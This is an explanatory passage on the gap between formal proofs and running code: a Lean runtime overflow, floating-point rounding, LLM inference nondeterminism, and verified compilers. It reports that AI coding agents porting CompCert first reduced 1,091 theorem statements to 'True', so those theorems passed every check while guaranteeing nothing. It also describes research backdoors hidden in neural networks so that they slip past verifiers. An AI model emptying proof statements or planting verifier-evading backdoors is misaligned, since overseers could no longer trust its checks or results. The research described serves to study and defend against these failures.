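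For comparison, a 7ASecurity audit of the C version of zlib lists two low-severity errors, an integer overflow in an allocation function and a buffer overrun in a decompression routine. The audit used different methods, but it shows that errors of this type still turn up in the original.

### How 24 + n became 23

The headers in a ZIP file give the size of each compressed item. Lean-zip's archive parser read this size, n, and called the runtime to read n bytes without first checking that the file was that long. The runtime computed 24 + n in 64-bit arithmetic to allocate a byte array with a 24-byte header and room for n bytes of data.

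If n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, and the processor keeps only 23. The runtime therefore allocated about 23 bytes and called C's file-reading function to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. The header alone filled the buffer, so all the data went into memory that belonged to something else. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow.

The sum wraps only if n is at least 2⁶⁴ − 24, which is true of just 24 possible values. A random choice would almost never hit one of them, but attackers routinely try the largest possible number. Other very large sizes caused the parser's crash:

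| Size in the ZIP header | Memory requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes | 1,024 bytes | Normal reading |
| 2⁶² bytes, about 4.6 exabytes | 2⁶² + 24 bytes | The allocation fails and the program crashes |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes | 23 bytes | The program writes outside its buffer |

The blogger had called the stripped library "purely the verified code", but no one had proved any theorems about the archive parser. If the parser had compared the claimed size with the length of the file, as the standard `unzip` program does, neither fault could have been triggered this way. Other projects have made both mistakes. According to a bug report about Go's *archive/zip*, a malformed archive could crash a program or exhaust its memory. Gamari fixed an overflow that made Haskell's *array* library allocate a smaller array than it recorded. His fix broke a test that had relied on the overflow.

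Lean's developers fixed the runtime within days. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), dated 14 April, the faulty read now reports an out-of-memory error. The developers also added checks to the other relevant allocation code, so that any future overflow there should crash the program instead of corrupting memory. A crash can still take a service offline, but it prevents an attacker from using the overflow to overwrite memory. The developers released the same fix for the previous version, also on 14 April, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026).

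### Was the verified program wrong?

Readers on Hacker News disagreed about what the experiment had shown. One commenter objected that the post's title implied a flaw in the proof, when the flaw was in the runtime. Another replied that lean-zip was a verified tool and had several bugs.

The first commenter is right about the theorem, which is an equation between functions defined in Lean. Neither fault is a counterexample, because the archive parser doesn't appear in the equation and 24 + n is never less than 24 in Lean's logic.

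The second is right about the program, because someone who used lean-zip to open an untrusted ZIP file could have suffered memory corruption, and a proof about `decompress` gave them no protection. The blogger's summary was that Lean had guaranteed the implementation "to be entirely free of implementation bugs". Such a user might have hoped for that, but the theorem proves much less.

De Moura's essay could encourage the same confusion. He argues that a verification platform should keep code and proofs in one system, "with no translation gap". This removes the need to translate the program into Lean from another language, but Lean still translates it to C and runs it on a C++ runtime. The blogger slightly overstates the danger when he writes that the overflow affected every Lean program that allocates a byte array. All of them contained the faulty code, but an attacker also needed a way to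 choose the array's size.

Even for data that lean-zip compressed itself, the theorem is stronger than what holds for the running program. A computer with little memory may be unable to decompress a 900 MB array, although decompression succeeds according to the theorem. A user can expect only that if the program finishes without running out of memory, it returns the original data, assuming that the compiler, runtime and processor work correctly.

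### Below the instruction-level model

Programmers can avoid relying on the compiler and much of the runtime by proving theorems about machine instructions, as s2n-bignum's developers do. Lean users have begun to build the processor models needed for such proofs. Amazon's LNSym models 64-bit Arm instructions. Lean's slides introduce Kraken, which models Intel-style 64-bit processors and is intended for sequential programs that use common registers and memory.

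ImperialViolet describes an attempt to use LNSym to prove that fast assembly routines match Lean functions, and then to run the assembly instead of the functions. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several AI models could extend it beyond those. One of LNSym's small examples, which counts the 1s in a binary number, needed more memory than the author's computer had.

The processor models behind s2n-bignum's proofs leave out speculative execution, which can reveal secrets. For example, a program may read element i of an array only after checking that i is within bounds. While waiting for the result of the check, the processor may predict that it will succeed and read the element early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the value, so the program's output is still correct. But the early read may have left a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory for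 recently used data, and an attacker can sometimes recover a secret by timing later reads, as in the Spectre attacks made public in 2018. The out-of-bounds read never happens in a model without speculation.

Hardware can also fail to follow its specification. Radiation or a faulty chip can flip a bit in memory, and a Rowhammer attack deliberately flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. Lean stores the number 5 as the word 11, and flipping the lowest bit changes that word to 10. The runtime would then treat the word as a memory address and probably crash when it tried to read from that address.

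Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but it doesn't help if the processor calculates wrongly. People can reduce this risk for a theorem by checking the same proof on several computers. A server has to get each answer right when it is needed, so its operators would have to run each calculation on more than one machine and compare the results before acting on them.

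## Neural networks verified on paper and run in floating point

Two computers that are working correctly can give different answers when they run the same neural network on the same input, because both round their results and may add the same numbers in different orders. Most proofs about neural networks treat them as computing with exact real numbers, without rounding.

### What a verifier proves

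A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, that training adjusts. A network that classifies images takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each class, such as each of the ten digits. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can alter that answer. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that no such change to a particular image will alter it.

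Let x* be the image, c the class the network gives it, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. Write s(x, i) for the score of class i on image x. The network is robust at x* if

s(x, c) > s(x, i) for every other class i and every image x within ε of x*.

A verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier accepts it, and complete if it accepts every robust case. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, expresses the robustness question as an optimization problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that this method could handle a network with more than 100,000 units.

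Incomplete verifiers save time by calculating bounds. Suppose two pixels x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the winning class leads by 2x₁ − x₂. The lead is then at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the predicted class can't change. The same method can fail to prove a true statement. If the lead is (x₁ + 0.1) − x₁, it is always 0.1, but bounding the two parts separately gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3.

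### How the order of a sum changes a decision

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, the format can't represent every whole number, and near 10⁸ it has only the multiples of 8. Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore gives 10⁸ again, and the order of a sum matters:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Suppose a network adds these three numbers and outputs "stop" if the result is above 0.5 and "go" otherwise. Over the real numbers, the sum is 1 in any order, so a verifier can prove that the network always outputs "stop". But a computer that uses the first order will output "go". Running the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem, because at that precision both orders give 1.

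Ordinary networks rarely contain numbers this far apart, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors change an answer only if two scores are almost equal or someone designed the network to magnify them.

The amount of rounding can also depend on a setting. Some NVIDIA processors have a fast mode, TF32, that reads only the first 10 binary digits of each input's fraction. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix in this mode can change it. For example, an entry of 1 + 2⁻¹¹ becomes 1. By default, PyTorch turns TF32 off for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions, the main operation in many image classifiers.

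### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images that proved a verifier wrong. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR10), and checked them with MIPVerify. Their search had three steps:

1. Dim an image until MIPVerify only just accepts the network as robust there.
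2. Among the images within ε of the dimmed one, find the one that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying within ε and keeping any change that narrows the lead, until the running network gives a different answer.

The third step succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, though it could never succeed if MIPVerify's claim were true of the running network. The cases covered 32 images from each collection, with the network run in five ways in PyTorch. On the photographs, the attack worked for 25 of the 32 images when the network used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, and for 6 when it used another algorithm on the same graphics processor (GPU).

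These images are at the very edge of what MIPVerify accepts, but Jia and Rinard argue that a small safety margin, such as verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, still guarantees nothing. This is particularly true if an attacker supplies the network and can choose weights that magnify the errors.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, had certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. The researchers built a new network that CROWN would wrongly certify. It contained a unit whose input could reach 0 but never exceed it in exact arithmetic, and the network changed its classification if the unit's output exceeded 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding pushed the output past this threshold in all five implementations. Multiplying the network's final scores by 10⁷ would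 make their size look ordinary.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside the verifier MIPVerify. They hid a backdoor, a change in behaviour that a trigger sets off, in a network designed to cause numerical errors in the verifier's solver. In a later test of eight verifiers, four detected the backdoor, three (including MIPVerify) missed it, and one stopped with an error.

That test was part of a broader study, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which calls a verifier theoretically sound if it is right about the real-valued network and practically sound if it is right about the network as deployed. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would resist the 2021 attack, but it could still be wrong about a deployed network that rounds.

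To show this, they built backdoors that respond to the computer running the network instead of the image. Each backdoor has a detector that adds a fixed list of numbers. Let ω be the point above which a floating-point format starts to skip whole numbers (2²⁴ for 32-bit, 2⁵³ for 64-bit). Adding 1 to ω gives ω again.

| Backdoor | Numbers to add | Exact sum | Backdoor opens if the sum is | Where it opened | Verifiers that missed it |
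|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | 1 | 0 | In 32-bit arithmetic | 8 of 8 |
| Order1 | Four of ω/4, then 1, then four of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 15 | Not 0 | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order2 | 512 of 1/256, then ω, −ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 8 |
| Order3 | 512 of 1, then ω, −ω | 512 | 0 | None of 8 environments | 8 of 8 |

They added the detectors to an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. An open backdoor shifted every answer to a neighbouring class, which cut the accuracy to 0.11%. Each of the eight environments used one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on the GPU, Order1 opened when the network processed one image at a time but stayed closed when it processed ten.

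The verifiers examined the first 100 test images. When they missed a backdoor, they generally certified 94 to 97 images, about as many as for the original network. All of them caught Order1, whose exact sum of 15 opens the backdoor even in the real-valued network. In the other three rows, the real-valued network is safe, so a verifier's result can be correct for that network but wrong for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, such as unusually wide bounds.

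The Order3 result is weaker evidence of danger, since no tested environment triggered that backdoor. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still catch it, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard. They also admit that huge weights make their backdoors easy to spot, though an attacker could spread these weights over several layers. The results mainly matter to someone who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has approved it. The experiments don't show that honestly trained networks often fail this way.

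### Language models on shared servers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and at "temperature 0" the program always picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always produce the same text.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

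Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish doesn't cause the variation in results, contrary to a common explanation. That explanation assumes the GPU adds the cores' results as they arrive, but the calculations a language model needs to generate text normally avoid additions whose order depends on timing. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

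The real cause was batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together. Each core can calculate a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another program for serving language models.

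This is a problem for any theorem that treats the model's answer as a function of the prompt. The server can return different results for the same prompt depending on other users' traffic, just as the OCaml function can return different results for the same argument depending on its hidden counter.

Small rounding differences can grow in a language model because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Yuan et al. (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. An early rounding difference can lead to a different chain and affect accuracy.

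### A compiler fault that dropped the likeliest token

Compilers can also change a network's arithmetic. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault in the software that picks each token for its Claude models. This software chooses at random among only the most probable tokens, which together typically make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability.

The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's TPU chips work natively with 32-bit numbers. By default, the compiler could run operations in 32-bit precision to make them faster. Some operations then identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list.

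As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.401, which rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. One step computes the maximum probability in 32 bits as 0.401. The next step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.401, so it discards the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for missing tokens at temperature 0. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, or whether debugging tools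 were on.

According to InfoQ (2025), the fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't reveal the loss of quality users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Two unrelated faults at about the same time made the reports harder to interpret. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the work in 32-bit arithmetic, which slightly reduced efficiency.

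A theorem about the network's scores would not have ruled this out, because the mistake came later, when the software chose a token from them. Other compilers for AI hardware have bugs too. PyTorch programs on NVIDIA GPUs, for example, depend on NVIDIA's compilers, and SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes random tests of one of these, ptxas. After three days, the tests had found 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, and a week later about 80. Several may have the same cause, but many of the failures involved fairly ordinary sequences of instructions.

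### Verifiers that account for rounding

One repair is to widen the verifier's bounds to include rounding errors, by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at each addition. Szász and colleagues prove that this is practically sound for sums if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and number format as the deployed network.

A verifier's bounds can be wrong if the network adds numbers in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, a verifier that calculates (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ gets exactly 2²⁴ + 2 without rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are equal. A network that calculates (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gets 2²⁴, which is outside those bounds. Trying every order would take far too long for large sums, and sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extremes is NP-hard, which means that no efficient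 method is likely to exist for all cases.

This repair therefore ties the proof to one way of running the network. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to the Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision chip would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They also considered exact solvers, but these would probably be too slow, and their results would apply only to networks run in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.

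Another option is to restrict the network's numbers so that rounding errors can't accumulate. Suppose every input to a layer is a multiple of *a*, every weight is a multiple of *b*, and no calculated sum is wrong by more than *E*. The exact sum is then a multiple of *ab*. If *ab* > 2*E*, the calculated sum is closer to the exact sum than to any other multiple of *ab*, so rounding it to the nearest multiple removes the error.

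For example, if a and b are both 1/16, the possible sums are 1/256 apart, and the method corrects any error smaller than 1/512. It can't correct the sum with 10⁸, where the possible results are 1 apart and the error can also be 1. The designer has to keep the numbers small enough for the condition to hold. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

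### Fixing the order of evaluation

Thinking Machines rewrote the operations whose order of addition had depended on batch size, so that the order was always the same. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the original code and 55 seconds with the rewritten code, which fell to 42 seconds after the company improved one of the operations. The new matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard version. The company had not put much effort into optimizing the code.

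A server can also avoid the problem by not combining requests, but *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, reports that this severely reduces how many requests it can handle. They also object to rewritten operations because they slow down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers.

A fixed order makes answers repeatable but not necessarily correct. A server that always calculates (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ will return 0 instead of 1 every time. A new GPU or a new version of PyTorch can also change the order. A fixed order does help verification, because there is one definite calculation to prove things about, but none of the verifiers above has been shown to handle a network anywhere near the size of the Qwen model. Some proposals aim instead for proofs about the software around a model.

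### One definition for running and proving

A verifier may check the wrong network, even before rounding becomes an issue. Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to another file format and give that file to the verifier. Some export tools record only the operations from one sample run, so they can miss a branch that the network takes on other inputs.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining the network in Lean. TorchLean turns the definition into a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and can interpret the same graph with different kinds of numbers. Proofs can use real numbers, bounds can use intervals, and execution can use IEEE32Exec, a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean. At the time, Lean's built-in floating-point numbers had no logical definition.

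George and colleagues proved that each basic arithmetic operation in IEEE32Exec gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits, as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. A user can therefore prove what the sum with 10⁸ gives both in real numbers and after rounding. Training a network depends on derivatives, and they also proved that TorchLean calculates these correctly over the real numbers for the operations it supports.

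IEEE32Exec's precise arithmetic is extremely slow. One stage of building a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean's methods for calculating bounds are also weaker than the best external tools. On 30 robustness questions about MNIST networks, TorchLean's methods proved 6, while an external solver found bounds for 13.

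TorchLean can check an external solver's results, so users don't have to trust the solver. However, the Lean program that checked the 6 cases used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers instead of IEEE32Exec, so those results still depend on the runtime's arithmetic.

TorchLean can also run networks on NVIDIA GPUs for speed, but the GPU routines are foreign functions declared `opaque` in Lean. Each routine is supposed to approximately match a specification in TorchLean. George and colleagues leave this match to testing or record it as an assumption, and they do the same for the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

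## Proving that the translation preserved the meaning

Compiler researchers have three ways to prove that executable code matches its source or specification. They can prove the compiler correct once for all programs, check each translation after the compiler produces it, or prove properties of the finished binary (the file of machine instructions) directly.

| Strategy | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust |
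|---|---|---|
| Verify the compiler | Every program it compiles | The descriptions of the source language and the processor, and any stage outside the proof |
| Validate each translation | One program, compiled once | The same two descriptions, and the checker that compares source and output |
| Verify the binary | Particular bytes | The description of the processor, and the tools that connect the bytes to a specification |

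CompCert follows the first strategy, and the assembly proofs in s2n-bignum follow the third.

### CakeML, from logic to machine code

CompCert's theorem starts from C, so it doesn't help someone who needs to run a function written in a proof assistant. The verified ML compiler CakeML covers the whole route from that function to executable code. In *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, Myreen (2021) recalls that he and Scott Owens started the project around 2012 because existing code generators gave users no theorem about the generated code.

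CakeML's developers work in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. Getting from the midpoint function `mid` in HOL4 to machine code takes three theorems:

1. A translator turns `mid` into a CakeML program, `mid_prog`, and proves that the program computes the same function. It constructs a new proof for every program, so a bug in the translator can make it fail but can't make HOL4 accept a wrong translation.
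2. HOL4 runs the compiler on `mid_prog` by logical inference. The result is a theorem of the form compile(mid_prog) = [a list of bytes].
3. A general theorem, which the developers proved once, guarantees that the compiler's output behaves like its input unless memory runs out.

Together they give a theorem that these bytes compute midpoints. It doesn't mention the compiler, so a reader can understand it without knowing how the compiler works. CakeML's integers have no upper limit, and the generated code includes a verified library for large ones, so the sum that wrapped around in 64-bit arithmetic is now correct. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the code also includes a verified garbage collector. Lean's compiled programs rely on unverified C and C++ for both large-integer arithmetic and memory management.

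The compiler is a HOL4 function, so the developers applied the same three steps to it. The translator turned `compile` into a CakeML program, and HOL4 then evaluated `compile` on that program. This produced machine code for the compiler and a theorem that the code implements `compile`. CakeML was the first project to do this entirely inside a proof assistant. MetaRocq's developers, by contrast, had to start from Rocq's old extractor.

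Myreen calls the exception for memory an "irritating get-out clause". Taken literally, it would allow a compiled program to stop immediately and report that it had run out of memory. The developers have since defined how much memory a CakeML program needs, so a user can prove that a particular program will fit in memory and the exception won't apply.

The theorem also assumes that something loads the program correctly. The compiler outputs code, data that must be in memory when the program starts, and a list of foreign functions that the program expects to find.

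Kanabar (2023) counted only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs, CompCert and CakeML, and added a third, PureCake, for a Haskell-like language. According to CakeML's *A Verified Implementation of ML*, PureCake builds on the CakeML compiler, which now produces code for six processor families.

### Checking one translation at a time

Tan and colleagues think that verifying a compiler not designed for verification, such as GCC, would take a prohibitive amount of work. Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998, instead treats the compiler as a black box. After each run, a separate checker tries to prove that the output refines the input.

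Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, give a small example, which happens to be the midpoint function again, this time in C with unsigned 32-bit integers:

```
uint avg (uint i, uint j) { return (i + j) / 2; }
```

GCC's translation for Arm processors contains no division:

```
add r0, r1, r0     // put r1 + r0 in r0
lsr r0, r0, #1     // shift r0 right by one bit
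bx  lr             // return
```

The arguments i and j arrive in the registers r0 and r1, and the result leaves in r0. The checker has to show that, for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs,

⌊((i + j) mod 2³²) / 2⌋ = ((j + i) mod 2³²) shifted right by one bit.

The two sums are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter here. Call the sum s and write it in binary:

s = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³¹b₃₁.

Halving s and rounding down removes b₀ and leaves b₁ + 2b₂ + … + 2³⁰b₃₁. Shifting the bits one place to the right gives the same number, so the translation is correct.

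A checker uses an automatic solver such as Z3 for this reasoning. The solver searches for values of i and j that make the two sides differ, and the check succeeds if the solver proves that there are none. With signed integers, it would find some, because C rounds −3/2 towards zero to give −1, but this shift would turn −3 into 2³¹ − 2.

The check on `avg` succeeds even though the function has the overflow bug. For i = 2³¹ and j = 2³¹ + 2, the C program and the machine code both return 1. Translation validation compares the machine code with the source, so it doesn't detect mistakes that both share.

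Loops are harder because the solver can only handle formulas of a fixed size. If a loop always runs four times, GCC may replace it with four copies of its body. The checker uses the solver to confirm that the original body can't run a fifth time, then compares both versions as straight-line code.

For a loop of unknown length, the checker needs an induction. Suppose a C program adds up n numbers of four bytes each:

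```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s = s + a[i];
```

A compiler may drop i and instead keep the address p of the next number, adding 4 to it in every round until p reaches a + 4n. The checker has to find a relation between the two loops. Here it is that p = a + 4i and that both running totals are equal. The proof then goes as follows:

1. At the start, i = 0 and p = a, and the totals are equal.
2. If the relation holds before a round, both loops add the number at address a + 4i. Then i grows by 1 and p by 4, so the relation still holds.
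3. The C loop stops when i = n and the compiled loop when p = a + 4n, so they stop together. On a 32-bit machine this requires 4n < 2³², which is true of any array that leaves room in memory for anything else.

This argument works like the one about the ticking clock and the two-bit counter, except that a program has to find the relation. Sewell and colleagues' tool searched for it by trial and error. For 33 of the 43 loops it handled, the first relation that passed a quick test was right. The other ten took 15 attempts on average, and one took 84.

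### The seL4 kernel's binary

The original Isabelle/HOL proof about seL4 went down only to the kernel's C source, about 9,500 lines. To avoid relying on CompCert's interpretation of C, Sewell and colleagues compiled the kernel with ordinary GCC and compared the binary with the same mathematical description of the C code that the existing proofs were about. They call this translation validation too, but their comparison covers the linker as well as the compiler and goes down to the instructions in the executable file.

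The comparison doesn't require GCC or Isabelle's C parser to follow the C standard. If both misinterpret a line in the same way, the theorem about the kernel still applies to the binary, but the comparison should fail if they interpret it differently.

The method has four steps:

1. Isabelle's description of each C function becomes a graph of simple operations. The researchers proved that the graph refines the description.
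2. A decompiler in HOL4 turns the machine code of each function into a mathematical function. It also proves that the two agree according to a detailed model of Arm instructions, which researchers at Cambridge wrote.
3. An unverified program converts this mathematical function into a second graph.
4. A checker compares the two graphs, using the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR.

The results depended heavily on how much GCC optimized the code:

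| | Optimization level 1 | Optimization level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Functions matched with C functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Left out | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the proofs covered every function that the original C proof covered. Of the 26 functions left out, 21 control the hardware directly, and the C proof had also left these abstract. Most of the failures at level 2 came from optimized loops that the tool could find no relation for, so they don't indicate errors in the binary. Level 2 is the standard setting, and using level 1 instead made the kernel's system calls 15% to 20% slower.

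Sewell and colleagues found small mismatches between the model of C and the compiler, but no compiler bugs. For example, the C parser treated enumeration types as 32 bits wide, while GCC used the shortest type that would hold the values. They changed seL4's source to avoid the difference.

The solvers have no small kernel like HOL4's. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating the check with more dependable tools.

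seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's users still have to trust:

- about 340 lines of Arm assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the management of caches and of the buffer that stores address translations
- the hardware, which must work as the model predicts
- devices that can write directly to memory, such as many network cards, which must not overwrite the kernel
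- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the assumption that the model includes every channel through which they could

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. They also single out virtual memory, which separates programs from each other and from the kernel. Their proof shows that the kernel meets certain conditions for using virtual memory safely, but Isabelle can't check whether the list of conditions is complete.

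This list is much easier to review than thousands of lines of C. It also depends on the configuration. It omits the compiler and linker only for some processor families, including 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, and only with the right compiler settings.

### Code that arrives with its proof

The seL4 team compiled and checked its own program. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, lets someone safely run a program from a stranger:

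1. The recipient publishes a policy, for instance that a program must never write outside its own block of memory.
2. The supplier sends machine code and a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's checker works out from the code itself which statement needs a proof, and checks that the supplier's proof establishes it.

If somebody alters the code in transit, the checker derives the statement to be proved from the altered code. The original proof will then usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. The recipient has to trust the checker, the policy and the model of the processor, but not the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

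In *Compilation Using Correct-by-Construction Program Synthesis*, Pit-Claudel (2016) built a compiler in Rocq that produces a correctness proof with each program. Combined with earlier tools, it turns database-style queries into assembly code. Users can safely add their own optimizations, because Rocq rejects the proof if an optimization is wrong. The proofs guarantee the right result only if the program terminates, and they don't cover the simple final step from assembly language to x86 code.

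Many systems send a certificate instead of a full proof, with just enough information for a checker to redo the important part of the work. In *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4*, Becker, Zyuzin and colleagues (2017) use this method for rounding errors. An analysis tool supplies a range and a maximum error for every part of a formula, and their checker, FloVer, verifies them. They proved FloVer correct and used CakeML to turn it into a verified binary, so the correctness proof extends to the code that runs. Their experiments exposed a subtle bug in Daisy, the tool that supplied the certificates.

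A checker without a complete proof is a weaker safeguard. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) presents an optimizer for programs in Scratch, a visual language popular with children. Its certificates only describe an edit, and the checker decides whether a player could notice it. For example, if a program moves a character twice before the screen redraws, the optimizer can delete the first move unless the character is drawing a line as it moves.

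An audit found eight unsafe edits that Si and Zhang's checker had accepted and their earlier tests had missed. In each case, the checker did not account for some way the player could see the difference. After repairs, it accepted no unsafe edits in a test with 4,278 altered edits. Si and Zhang proved its two central procedures correct in Lean, but they only tested the deployed Python program against the Lean version, so the checker itself has a gap between its verified model and the code that runs.

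### CompCert in Lean, in six weeks

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years of work over five years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person directing AI coding agents moved the verified part of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The source was 149,038 lines of Rocq, and the result is 391,963 lines of Lean. The agents completed all 4,908 proof obligations on the project's list using only Lean's three standard axioms.

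The agents worked in more than 12,000 sessions and processed at least 83.5 billion tokens, mostly text they had already read. The person sent 1,071 messages and gave technical direction in only three. The rest organized the work or discussed what the agents had done.

The agents' first translation reduced the statements of 1,091 theorems to `True`. Lean accepts a proof of `True` immediately, so these theorems passed every check but guaranteed nothing. Other agents found the errors by comparing the Lean statements with the Rocq originals before most of the proof work began. Review and repair used 59% of the tokens, more than twice as many as the automated search for proofs.

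The final theorem has the same form and the same limits as CompCert's, and covers Intel-style 64-bit processors. Users still have to trust:

- the descriptions of C and of the assembly language, and the assumptions about calls to outside code
- CompCert's unverified code for reading C and printing assembly, and the system's assembler and linker
- Lean's kernel and standard axioms, which replace Rocq's
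- Lean's compiler and runtime, and the C compiler that processes Lean's output, which replace Rocq's extractor and OCaml
- new, unverified code that passes programs between the old OCaml parts and the new Lean part

No theorem connects the Lean version to the Rocq version, so an error in the Lean description of C could weaken the result without breaking a proof. Wang and colleagues compared the two compilers on about 18,800 programs and found identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. Whenever they deliberately broke a stage, the comparison detected it. These tests stop before the compiler assigns variables to registers. They also can't check the description of C itself, so the project relies on the agents' reviews for that.

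The port takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program, but agents may find it easier to improve. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours with each version. In Lean, it added three verified optimizations, and the compiled test programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert. In Rocq, it added none, and the programs ran in 2.3% less time. One attempt in each language isn't enough to tell whether Lean itself made the difference.

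### Tests, certificates and proofs in Axon

Martin Rinard, one of CompCert4Lean's creators, had earlier supervised Claude Code as it wrote a compiler, Axon, in 34 days. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, which compiles a small language inspired by Fortran. About 31,000 of Axon's 38,000 lines of Lean are theorems and their proofs.

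Axon combines two of the strategies. The agent proved once that the basic translation from source to assembly is correct. Each optimization instead produces a certificate for each program it changes. The certificate contains claims about the variables before and after the change, like p = a + 4i, and a verified checker tests them. If the check fails, the compiler discards the optimization and continues with the previous version of the program.

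Rinard compared the bugs that each technique found:

| Technique | A bug it found | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The compiled code used a register that macOS reserves | Took the agent almost no effort | Can miss rare cases |
| Certificates | An optimization assumed that a loop which sets a variable to a constant never sets it to anything else | Optimizations can change without new proofs | Compilation is slower |
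| Full verification | The compiler produced no code for copying certain floating-point variables | Covers rare cases | Finding proofs took most of the agent's time |

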